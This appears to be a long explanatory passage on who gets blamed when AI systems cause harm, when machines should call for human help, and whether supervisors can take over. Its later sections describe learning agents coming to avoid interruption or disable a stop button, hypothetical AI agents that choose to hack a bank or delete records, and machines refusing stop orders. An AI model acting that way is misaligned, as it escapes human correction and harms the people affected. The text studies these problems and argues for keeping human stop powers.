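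Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no difference in how people blamed humans and machines. Their three studies, with 628 participants, covered driving, medicine and military decisions, and in each story a human and a machine acted independently. Participants blamed whichever of them had broken a norm, and in the third study they blamed one party less when they blamed the other more. People may treat a machine that shares the driving with a human partly as that person's tool, but judge a machine by its own conduct when it acts separately. That would reconcile the findings, although nobody seems to have tested both arrangements with the same stories.

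### The Path Model of Blame

These results mostly fit the *Path Model of Blame*, which the psychologists Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe proposed in 2014. It describes how people decide on blame through a series of questions:

1. Did this party cause the harm? If not, there is little reason to blame it.
2. Did it act intentionally? If so, blame depends on its reasons.
3. If it did not, should it have prevented the harm?
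4. Could it have prevented the harm?

Nguyen and colleagues tested the model on 199 Americans acting as mock jurors, using only accidental harms. The jurors answered yes-or-no versions of these questions about each party, then divided the fault. In 84 per cent of the pairs where a juror's answers ranked one party above the other, the juror gave the higher-ranked party at least as much fault. Shuffling the shares at random would have produced 58 per cent. When a juror gave identical answers about two parties, their shares were within 10 points of each other in only 37 per cent of pairs, compared with 27 per cent expected by chance.

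The model therefore predicts fairly well who gets more fault, but it poorly predicts how much fault each party gets. The test was also easier than a trial, because the researchers supplied a one-line description of the facts behind each answer. In a real case, the parties would argue about whether the driver could have stopped.

People can easily get the fourth question wrong. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), people blame drivers even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. Observers who overestimate what a supervisor can do in the last second or two can create a moral crumple zone while believing they are blaming someone who had a choice.

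### Who gets the blame for a bank theft?

With AI agents, a person can also ask for something harmless and the machine can choose a harmful way to provide it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested this with stories about a man, Henry Brown, and an AI system that hacks hundreds of bank accounts. In one version, Henry tells the system to break into the bank. In another, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the system itself decides to hack the accounts.

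About 160 people in the UK and US read these stories or a third version. Another 160 read stories with the roles reversed, in which the AI gives the instruction and Henry does the hacking. The average blame scores, out of 100, were:

| Instruction | Who gave it | Who did the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| "Break into the bank" | Human: 86.7 | AI: 47.4 |
| "Make money" | Human: 49.7 | AI: 73.7 |
| "Break into the bank" | AI: 57.3 | Human: 87.1 |
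| "Make money" | AI: 25.9 | Human: 93.9 |

When only one party chose the crime, participants blamed that party more, whether it was the human or the AI. When one ordered the crime and the other carried it out, they blamed the human more, whichever role the human had. Humans received blame scores at least 20 points higher than the AI for doing the same thing. For example, a human who decided to hack the bank scored 93.9, and an AI that made the same decision scored 73.7.

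Carro and Lagnado think participants saw the AI as less free to refuse an order. That is plausible, but the wording may have contributed, since it described Henry as "a malicious user" when he ordered the theft and as "a user" when he asked for money.

The scores are also hard to interpret as shares of fault. In the third version, Henry only tells the AI that he wants money for a political campaign, and the AI decides to seek power and rob the bank. His score was still 49.4, almost the same as when he had asked for the money. Describing one's plans to a chatbot hardly seems to deserve that much blame.

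### Adding the developer

A later experiment added the developer to the story. In the version where Henry only asked for money, the developer had failed to run adequate security tests and received the most blame, 82.2 points. Henry's score fell from 49.7 to 36.4, even though the new story gave him an extra failing by having him leave the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. The AI's score did not change significantly.

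His score was lower still, at 28.2, when the researchers left out the developer and described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Participants could have given every party 100 points, yet they blamed Henry less when there were more parties to blame, much as a party's Shapley share can shrink when a model includes more parties. These comparisons are tentative because the researchers recruited the groups separately, and the later groups were about eight years older on average.

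Carro and Lagnado regard their findings as evidence against a responsibility gap, since people still held humans responsible when the AI acted by itself. But the responsibility gap concerns whether anyone deserves blame, and people can blame someone who doesn't deserve it. The developer in their story had also neglected testing, so a human was at fault.

People can blame a company even when the user of its technology has not failed in an obvious way. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024) compared drivers with users of autonomous vehicles, and soldiers with those who handed their duties to robots. Participants blamed manufacturers and executives more when the human was less involved in the harm or knew less about the programming behind it. This held whether participants rated each party separately or divided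 a fixed total of blame among them.

These experiments suggest that people who hear only that the Austin operator and the car's software both made a mistake will probably blame the operator more than the software. They may blame the operator less if they also hear who wrote the prompt.

### Where does the AI's share go?

Courts cannot assign fault to an AI system, but jurors may still want to. Nguyen and colleagues gave each of their 199 mock jurors two of four stories, all involving a $100,000 loss. In one, a restaurant owner asked an AI agent to speed up his website, and it deleted his neighbour's business records to free up space on their shared server. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks for both stories, 69 (36 per cent) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one.

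One juror blamed the AI most for the lost records because it had deleted them without checking with anyone. Another gave it some of the blame but said it could only do what the company's settings allowed. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI more if they think it has a mind. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between the two, but they asked about the AI systems jurors used in daily life, not the one in the story.

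The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. They use the term *blame leakage* for cases in which the AI's share moves to the victim or the user instead of the company. Three jurors who had started with the same figures for a story about a leaked manuscript show why it is hard to measure:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
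|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Juror C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company, so no blame leaked. Juror C increased the shares of the victim and the user and reduced the company's, so blame leaked on any measure. It is harder to tell whether blame leaked with Juror B, who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, as if the AI had never been involved.

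If the company should absorb all of the AI's fault, juror B's answer counts as leakage, as do 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73 per cent). If proportional scaling is acceptable, only 26 of 95 judgements count (27 per cent), leaving out two in which the AI had received all the fault and there was nothing to scale. Jurors never blamed the AI in the other three-quarters of judgements. When those are included, leakage affected about 18 per cent of all judgements by the first standard and 7 per cent by the second.

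The broad measure makes sense if a company should answer for its AI system as it would for an employee. But it can count good reasoning as leakage. In another story, an AI system gave safe diet advice and told people with kidney conditions to see a doctor. A man with such a condition ignored the warning, added a fast that his friend had recommended, and ended up in hospital. A juror who first blamed the AI a little and then moved that share to the man or his friend may have corrected a mistake. About a quarter of the 97 judgements came from this story and another in which the company had not contributed to the harm.

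Leakage can be expensive for a victim. If the user has no money and each defendant owes only its own share of the $100,000, the victim would collect $55,000 under juror A's figures, $47,000 under juror B's and $30,000 under juror C's. Joint and several liability would let the victim collect the user's share from the company too, but not the money lost by being assigned more of the fault. On the broad measure, the victim's share of the fault rose in 40 of the 97 judgements.

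### Do jurors adjust fault to change the payment?

Finally, the jurors learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and saw the result on a calculator. Some saw only rules under which payments change gradually. Others also saw a rule with a threshold, such as one that gives victims nothing if they are at least 50 per cent at fault.

Jurors who had learned about a threshold moved across it in only 10 of 258 judgements, and nine of those changes helped the victim. In the comparison group, where jurors did not know about the thresholds, 3 of 131 judgements crossed one. Combining all four rules, Nguyen and colleagues estimate that learning about a threshold made a final division on the victim's side of it 3.9 percentage points more likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 7.6. No single rule had a clear effect.

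None of the jurors who crossed a threshold mentioned the rule in their explanations, though one wrote that the company should be "fined at a higher rate". Another assumed, without support in the story, that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, and raised its share from 10 per cent to exactly 51 per cent, the point at which it would owe everything. A third reduced the victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent and called it "a small adjustment".

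The study offers weaker evidence that jurors follow the rule barring victims with even slight fault from recovering damages than it does for some other rules. Before learning about this rule, jurors had assigned the victim between 1 and 20 per cent of the fault in only 23 per cent of the relevant judgements. In most of the other judgements, there was no small share for jurors to remove, so the experiment had few chances to detect them evading the rule.

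### Blame for overruling a machine

Ordinary people's judgements of blame may also discourage intervention. In the first experiment by Awad and colleagues, the statistical model implies an average score of about 85 for a human who wrongly overrides a correct driver, and about 76 for one who fails to correct a mistaken driver. One reason is that the first person alone is at fault, while the second shares the fault with the driver. But a supervisor who is unsure whether to intervene may notice only that they would be blamed less for doing nothing.

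Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked a representative sample of 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and whose decision then harmed the patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, say the American evidence suggests that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting such advice. If so, a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the system's errors is asking them to take a legal risk each time they reject its advice.

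### From short stories to real juries

In most of these stories, the reader knows who made a mistake, whereas a real jury has to work that out from conflicting evidence and may learn much more about the people involved. The jurors in *Benavides* heard about McGee's 23 earlier Autopilot strikeouts and Tesla's decision to let him keep using it. They blamed the human more than the company, as the 2020 experiments would predict, but their $200 million punitive award does not suggest that they were reluctant to blame a manufacturer. One verdict cannot settle whether juries are biased, particularly when the driver may have deserved the larger share of the blame.

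The experiments also record individual opinions, whereas jurors deliberate. Discussion might correct a careless answer or turn a slight majority view into a unanimous one. Franklin and colleagues expect social influence and press coverage to magnify small differences, but their participants did not talk to each other.

Mock jurors also differ from real ones in some respects. All the participants in the study by Nguyen and colleagues had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. Nationality may matter too. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) compared people in the US, Japan and Germany. They thought an act was about equally wrong whether a human or a robot pilot did it, but they held the human more responsible. The difference in responsibility was nearly twice as large in Germany as in the US.

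Researchers cannot detect blame leakage in real verdicts, because the verdict form never lists the AI system. Verdicts can provide some evidence about how jurors respond to fault thresholds. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Eli Best and John Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim in states where doing so would bar the claim. This suggests that real jurors sometimes consider how the percentages they assign will affect the claim, although other differences between the states could explain the result.

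## When should a machine call for a person, and what should that person be able to do?

Designers decide well in advance when a machine calls for help and what the person who answers can do, though jurors may still blame a person for failing to step in. If the machine calls too rarely, it makes mistakes that someone could have prevented, but calling too often wastes people's time and may lead them to answer carelessly.

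### Weighing a call against a mistake

A simple rule compares expected costs. The machine should call for a person if

expected loss from acting alone > cost of delay + expected loss from human error

Suppose a machine gets 2 per cent of its decisions wrong, a person would get 0.5 per cent wrong, and each mistake costs 1,000. Acting alone then has an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000, or 20. The expected loss from human error is 0.005 × 1,000, or 5. The right choice depends on the delay:

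| Cost of delay | Acting alone | Calling a person | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Call |
| 20 | 20 | 20 + 5 = 25 | Act alone |

When the delay penalty is 15, the machine should act alone instead of calling a person, even though the decision is just as dangerous in both rows. A company that answers calls slowly therefore gives its machines an incentive to take risks without calling.

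The decision to call also depends on whose losses are counted. The company and its passenger bear the delay, but a mistake may harm a child at a bus stop. If the company expects to pay only 300 of every 1,000 in losses, acting alone costs it 6 and calling costs it 6.5, even with the shorter delay. It would then choose to act alone even though calling has a lower total cost to everyone. Liability rules that make the company pay the full loss would correct this.

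The rule also assumes that the machine can wait safely. A robotaxi stopped for a school bus can wait for an answer, but one travelling at 60 miles per hour needs something safe to do until a person answers.

### A machine that does not know when it is wrong

An average error rate of 2 per cent can hide large differences between cases. Imagine that nine decisions in ten are easy and the machine gets 0.1 per cent of them wrong, while it gets 19.1 per cent of the hard ones wrong. The average is still 2 per cent. With a delay cost of 20, the expected cost per decision is:

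- 20 if the machine never calls;
- 25 if it always calls;
- 3.4 if it calls only in the hard cases (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25).

People probably make more mistakes in hard cases too, because a picture that confuses the software may also confuse a person. But even if people got 5 per cent of the hard cases wrong, calling a person only for hard cases would cost 7.9.

This saving depends entirely on the machine recognising hard cases. If it is as confident in the hard cases as in the easy ones, it never calls for a person, and the cost goes back to 20. Uber's software in Tempe repeatedly predicted that Elaine Herzberg would stay out of the car's path, so its estimates gave it no reason to call.

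Engineers can check a machine's confidence against its record, for example by counting how many of the decisions it rated 99 per cent certain were correct. This helps only if new cases resemble the old ones. A cruder protection is a fixed trigger, such as calling a person about every school bus, however certain the software is. Fixed triggers produce unnecessary calls, but they do not depend on the machine's confidence estimates.

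### How ready is the person to step in?

The expected-cost rule also takes for granted that a person will respond. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, drop that assumption. In their model, either the machine or the person has control at any moment, and both want the lowest total cost. When the machine has control, the best choice depends on four quantities:

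- **D** is the extra future cost of leaving control with the machine instead of the person.
- **h** is the cost of the person taking over, including effort and lost attention to other things.
- **a** is the cost of the machine requesting a handover.
- **p** is the person's readiness to override, meaning the chance that they will take control when the machine has not asked them to.

If we measure each option against having the person in control already, the costs are:

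| Option | Expected cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| Stay autonomous | D | D is below h/p |
| Human override | h + (1 − p)D | D is between h/p and a/(1 − p) |
| Agreed handover | h + a | D is above a/(1 − p) |

With h = 0.3, a = 0.2 and p = 0.7, the machine should keep control while D is below about 0.43. Between 0.43 and 0.67, the person should override it without waiting for a request. Above 0.67, a failed override would be so damaging that the machine should request a handover.

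The middle region exists only if p is at least h/(h + a), which is 0.6 here. If p is lower, relying on the person to override is never the best option, and the machine should choose between the other two by requesting a handover once D exceeds h + a, or 0.5. It should therefore ask earlier when the person is less likely to act unprompted.

Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating p by counting how often a person has overridden the machine when it had not asked for help, and alerting the person if the count is too low. But a low count may only mean that the machine has been doing well, so it would be better to consider only cases where someone later judged that an override was needed.

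A companion paper, *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), uses the same equations but defines p as the chance that an attempted override succeeds. This seems to fit the model better, because the person incurs the cost h even if the override fails. The two definitions call for different remedies, since an inattentive person may need an alert, while a person whose commands arrive late needs a better connection.

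Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated drone descending to a set height over three seconds. Their switching policy had an average cost of 40.5, which was 6 per cent less than constant human control and 11 per cent less than constant autonomy. A simpler policy, which gave the person control whenever the drone was too far from its target, had a cost of 55.3, higher than never switching. The "person" was another control program, and the researchers chose its readiness in advance, so the test provides little evidence about real operators. It does show that calling for help whenever performance drops can be worse than not calling.

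### When users of web agents step in

People differ greatly in how readily they intervene. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each worked with an AI agent on 20 tasks, such as searching for flights or used cars, on real websites. The users could pause the agent or take over at any time. On the ten tasks the researchers set, users did an average of 1.6 out of 8.7 steps themselves. On the ten tasks users chose, they did an average of 0.9 out of 7.

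Users often stepped in because the agent had made a mistake or was repeating itself. Some had preferences they hadn't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste, and realised this only when they saw what the agent was choosing. Others took over because the agent had trouble with drop-down menus, or because they wanted to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current agents would probably need less correction, though even a better model has no access to preferences the user has never expressed.

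The researchers sorted the users into four groups:

- *Hands-off* users almost never intervened.
- *Hands-on* users intervened often and regularly swapped control with the agent.
- *Collaborative* users made short, early corrections and then handed control back.
- *Takeover* users intervened rarely and late, and then usually finished the task themselves.

Predicting these interventions proved difficult. Users stepped in at 37 of the 251 steps in the test data, so a program that always predicted "no intervention" would be right 85.3 per cent of the time. The best model that Guo and colleagues trained had the same accuracy, but it was more useful because it correctly predicted eight of the 37 interventions, with eight false alarms. One general-purpose model correctly predicted 21, with 74 false alarms.

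They then built their trained models into an agent that asked for help only when it expected the user to step in. Sixteen people rated this agent 36.8 per cent higher on average than the original 20 users had rated the earlier version. Only four people had used both, and the researchers did not assign users to versions at random, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

An agent trained this way learns when users do intervene, which may not be when they should. If it were trained on hands-off users, it would learn never to ask, even before an irreversible payment. Predicting interventions is a reasonable way to learn how much a user wants to be consulted about minor purchases such as toothpaste, but serious risks need triggers that don't depend on the user's habits.

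### Whom to ask, and for what

Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, organise the design around four questions. The table applies them to the Austin incident and to a company's purchasing agent:

| | Austin robotaxi | Purchasing agent (imagined) |
|---|---|---|
| **When** does the machine call? | When it needs to know whether a vehicle is a school bus with active signals | When an order exceeds $5,000 or the supplier is new |
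| **Who** answers? | Any available operator in a general pool | The manager who controls that budget |
| **What** can they do? | Answer a question | Approve, reject or change the order |
| **By which channel?** | A prompt on an operator's screen | A text message if the offer is about to expire, otherwise email |

Cheng and Cheng argue that companies should handle these questions in one separate system shared by all their agents, instead of writing approval rules into each agent. A company could then change a spending limit in one place and keep all its approvals in one record. Each request would show the reviewer the proposed action, the state of the task, the agent's confidence and any relevant constraints.

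They also suggest that the company may be able to safely automate the kinds of actions people repeatedly approve. This is risky where reviewers are overloaded, because approvals given without reading look the same in the record as careful ones. Before removing the reviewer, the company should check a sample of the approved actions for mistakes.

Designers also have to decide what the machine should do if nobody answers. The safest default for a payment is usually not to pay, but a car in a fast lane has no similarly safe default because doing nothing is also dangerous.

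### More than a stop button

A person who can only approve or stop a machine may have no good option when it is mostly right. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, proposes a wider set of powers. *Intervenability* is the property of a system that lets people change its behaviour temporarily, in several ways, without shutting it down for good. Herrmann describes six levels, ordered by how much planning they require:

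| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the machine | Interrupting automatic parking until a group of children has passed |
| 2 | Takes fine control, or changes a single decision | Driving through roadworks |
| 3 | Changes data, a rule or a threshold for a time | Reducing a car's speed on a scenic road |
| 4 | Makes a change to see what happens | Raising an alarm threshold to test whether the alarm was needed |
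| 5 | Makes a change that applies in future | Reducing garden watering for several days |
| 6 | Changes several linked processes, allowing for side effects | Delaying several appliances in a smart home until the sun is out |

Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan actions and did not test them. They look too coarse for emergencies, because Level 2 covers both giving a short command such as "slow down" and taking over the steering. Steering a car out of danger is much harder than giving a command, especially for someone who has not been watching the road.

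The idea of a temporary change is more useful than the exact levels. Some truck drivers switch off automatic braking near motorway entrances, because merging cars can trigger unwanted braking, and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann suggests a button that briefly suspends automatic braking and then turns it back on. The system needs to record each use, because if drivers press the button at every entrance, the manufacturer should change the software. The driver also needs to see whether automatic braking is on.

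*AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for a robot that travels on pavements. Instead of steering with a joystick, a remote operator can type an instruction, sketch a path on the video or draw an arrow for speed and direction, and the robot handles the detailed movements. In a simulated test, this reduced the frequency of human takeovers by more than 44 per cent. On 16 real routes totalling about 2.8 kilometres, people controlled the robot for 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 17 per cent for three other systems. The paper also reports about 17 emergency interventions per 100 metres, which is hard to reconcile with so little human control unless each lasted a fraction of a second.

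### When stopping is dangerous

A stop button is still essential, but people may hesitate to use it if restarting is slow and expensive. Herrmann points out that they may then let a faulty process continue or find an unofficial way around it. Stopping can also cause harm itself:

- A car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash.
- A trading program that stops after buying one asset and before selling another leaves its owner with a risk that the second trade was meant to cancel.
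- An AI agent that stops while moving files may have deleted the originals before finishing the copies.

In a network, stopping one agent does not stop the work it has already passed to others. If the purchasing agent has asked another company's agent to negotiate, a stop command has to reach that agent too, or at least cancel its authority to agree to anything.

People usually need a way to bring the machine to a safe state, which takes preparation. The trading program could complete or reverse the pair of trades, and the file-moving agent could keep the originals until it had checked the copies. Even a planned move to a safe state can cause harm, as in the Cruise crash in San Francisco, where the car dragged the injured woman while pulling over. A person therefore needs to be able to order either an immediate halt or a controlled stop, and to see enough to choose between them.

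### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL Boeing cargo plane were flying towards each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried a collision warning system that exchanged signals with the other aircraft's system, so that one would tell its crew to climb and the other would tell its crew to descend. A controller in Zurich was also responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart. The final seconds went as follows:

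1. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller noticed the danger and told the Tupolev to descend.
2. Seven seconds later, the automatic systems told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.
3. The controller, whose screen did not show the automatic orders, repeated his instruction to the Tupolev.
4. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed the machine, so both aircraft descended and collided.

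All 71 people on board died. The controller was working two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled a visual warning and the main telephone lines. Each crew had some reason to trust the order it obeyed. German investigators found that the Tupolev crew had followed the wrong order, but also that the international rules and the instructions for pilots were incomplete and partly contradictory.

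The aviation authorities responded by deciding in advance which instruction takes priority. Pilots must now follow the automatic order even if a controller contradicts it, and tell the controller they are doing so. The controller must then stop telling that aircraft to climb or descend until the conflict is over. A later version of the software can also reverse its orders if one crew does the opposite.

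Giving the machine priority makes sense here because the two systems share the aircraft's current heights and coordinate their orders, and there is no time for discussion, but that doesn't mean machines should generally overrule people. The case shows that everyone has to know which order counts, and that the person who loses authority has to know they have lost it. Robotaxi companies face a similar question when a police officer waves a car forward and a remote operator tells it to wait.

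The controller was also blamed, and in 2004 a man whose wife and children had died in the crash killed him. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic control company, which had tolerated having only one controller on duty at night.

### When should a machine refuse human advice?

The expected-cost rule can also help a machine decide whether to act on an operator's answer or ask again. Suppose a car's sensors indicate a 50 per cent chance that a school bus has its signals on, and operators answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. If an operator answers "No", the chance that the signals are on is still 5 per cent. If passing the bus illegally counts as a loss of 1,000, driving on has an expected loss of 50. The car should ask again if a second answer would reduce the expected loss by more than asking would add to it.

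If the sensors had indicated a 90 per cent chance, a "No" would reduce it only to

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32 per cent

and the car should clearly not proceed on that answer alone. In the 50 per cent case, a second "No" from an operator who judged independently would reduce the chance to about 0.3 per cent. Two operators looking at the same blurred picture are not independent, however, so the second might need a different camera view.

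A machine is most justified in refusing an instruction when it can do so safely and has good evidence that the person is wrong. A car that refuses to pass a school bus usually loses only time. It should tell the operator why it is waiting and let them call in someone else.

Refusing an order to stop is much harder to justify. People need the power to stop a machine because its own assessment may be wrong, and they lose much of that protection if the machine checks the order against that assessment before stopping. Herrmann accepts that designers could let a system end a human intervention that might lead to danger. That may be reasonable if someone has accidentally suspended a truck's brakes, but the system should then return to a safe state rather than resume what it was doing.

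### Machines that learn to avoid interruption

A machine that obeys every order may still learn to avoid situations in which people give orders. This can happen in *reinforcement learning*, where a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside to protect it. Roughly speaking, this lowers the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the interruptions accidentally teach the robot to stay indoors and neglect its main job.

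A more capable robot might learn to disable the button. Orseau and Armstrong therefore call a learning agent *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, it learns to behave as well as it would if nobody interrupted it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings.

Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of each action from the reward it brings plus the value of what comes next. To value what comes next, Q-learning uses the best available action, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, even if a person forced it. Suppose continuing is worth 10, being interrupted is worth 0, and interruptions happen half the time. Q-learning ignores the interruptions and values the next step at 10. Sarsa values it at 5, so it learns to avoid that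 situation. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, unless Sarsa is changed to use the action the agent would have chosen for itself.

The proofs rely on the strong assumptions that the number of situations is finite, that the agent can get from any situation to any other, and that it keeps trying every action in every situation. If people always interrupted the agent in the same place and it always obeyed, it could never explore beyond that point, so it has to ignore some interruptions early on. One permitted schedule sets the chance of obeying at step *t* to 1 − c/log *t*, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the agent would obey 86 per cent of the time at step 1,000 and 93 per cent at step one million. A smaller c brings obedience sooner but leaves fewer opportunities to explore. Ignoring interruptions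 would be unacceptable in a car on a public road, although it may be tolerable in a simulator.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn in a far wider range of environments but that no computer could run. They leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Most reinforcement learning of language models uses these methods, so the theorems offer little assurance about current AI agents. The theorems also do not cover an agent that infers, without any experience of interruptions, that someone might stop it from finishing its task.

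### Several learners on one road

Interruptions can distort learning in another way when several machines learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn rewards for speed and a small penalty for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. When snow falls and Adam needs to slow down, his brake still works, but he can't use it safely because Bob's car is too close.

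Giving each car a learning method that is safe for a single agent would not solve this, because Bob's car learns from interruptions to Adam's. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore set a different standard. Interruptions must not prevent the machines from exploring, and what each machine learns from a given situation and action must not depend on how likely interruptions are.

The paper proves that Q-learning can meet this standard if every machine observes what all the others do. It fails if each machine observes only its own actions. For example, two programs might earn a reward whenever they choose the same option. If an operator keeps forcing one program to choose option 1, the other learns that option 0 seldom earns the reward, but it can't detect that the interruptions are the cause. The remedy is to signal every machine whenever someone interrupts any of them, and to have them all discard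 that step from their learning.

This could make a large fleet discard nearly all its experience. If each of 3,000 cars had a 0.1 per cent chance of being interrupted at each step, at least one would be interrupted in 95 per cent of steps. A practical system would probably have to signal only to nearby cars. The theorem covers learners that store their estimates in tables, and El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. Even where the theorem applies, interruptions can push the machines towards one stable pattern of behaviour over another, because they affect which situations the machines encounter most often.

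A company can create the same incentive without a stop button. If it trains its software to minimise the number of calls to remote operators, the software may learn to call less often without becoming safer. A better score would penalise unnecessary calls, but penalise each failure to make a necessary call more heavily. Someone has to review decisions the machine made alone to find those failures.

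## Can a person who has not been watching take over?

A call for help is useful only if the person who answers can work out what is going on and still knows how to do the job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation undermines both abilities. She was writing mainly about industrial plants and aircraft, and her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. People keep the rest, which tend to be the hardest, including failures that nobody foresaw.
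2. People need practice to stay good at a task, and a machine that nearly always works gives them very little.
3. They also need an up-to-date picture of the system. Someone who has been running a plant by hand already has one, but someone who has been watching dials must build it during the emergency.
4. People are bad at watching for rare events. Even motivated observers lose concentration within about half an hour.
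5. If a company installed the machine because it decides faster than people, no person can check its decisions as it makes them.

The more reliable the machine, the less prepared its supervisor is likely to be to take over. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were in roughly this position when their autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic.

Bainbridge's argument implies that people will handle emergencies less well, but not that there will be more accidents. Suppose automation cuts emergencies from 100 a year to 5, while the chance that a person mishandles one rises from 10 to 50 per cent. Accidents still fall from 10 a year to 2.5.

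### Lost attention and lost skill

Researchers call this loss of awareness and skill the *out-of-the-loop problem*. The engineer Mica Endsley defines *situation awareness* as noticing what matters, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A driver with good situation awareness sees brake lights ahead, realises that the traffic is stopping, and foresees that the lorry behind may not stop in time.

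In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of a computer adviser, which then failed. People who had left the decisions to the computer understood the situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves than people who had stayed more involved. Skills have little time to fade in a short experiment, so these people probably did worse because they had been taking in information passively.

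Skill fades more slowly. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* covered four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

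Manual skills seem to last better than the mental skills a supervisor needs most. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument.

A few extra seconds and a clear display may be enough for someone who has lost track of events to take over, but they will not help someone who no longer knows how to respond.

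### From hands on the wheel to driving well

Most measurements of takeover come from driving simulators. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They were faster if the situation was urgent, if the alert made a sound or vibrated, or if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment.

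That last finding suggests that simulator studies may overestimate how well drivers take over, since someone who has had three takeover requests in an hour is more likely to expect another than an owner whose car has driven itself without trouble for six months.

The spread in how long drivers take to resume control matters more than the average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people to take over at 70 miles per hour when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 26 seconds. A law that sets a deadline for taking over, as the UK's will, therefore has to allow for slow drivers.

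Even after taking the wheel, drivers need time before their steering is stable again. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues, *Transition to Manual* (2014), this took around 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off. A driver can therefore count as having taken over in three seconds and still be driving badly half a minute later. The safety driver in Tempe looked up about one second before the impact, which is less time than most drivers need even to take the wheel.

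Remote operators start with less context than someone in the car. A Waymo operator answers questions instead of steering, which is easier, but still has to make sense of a scene they have never seen.

### Approving actions without reading them

AI agents can usually wait for a person, and many pause for consent before doing anything important. This should make supervision easier, but people who see many of these requests tend to stop reading them, which researchers call *approval fatigue*.

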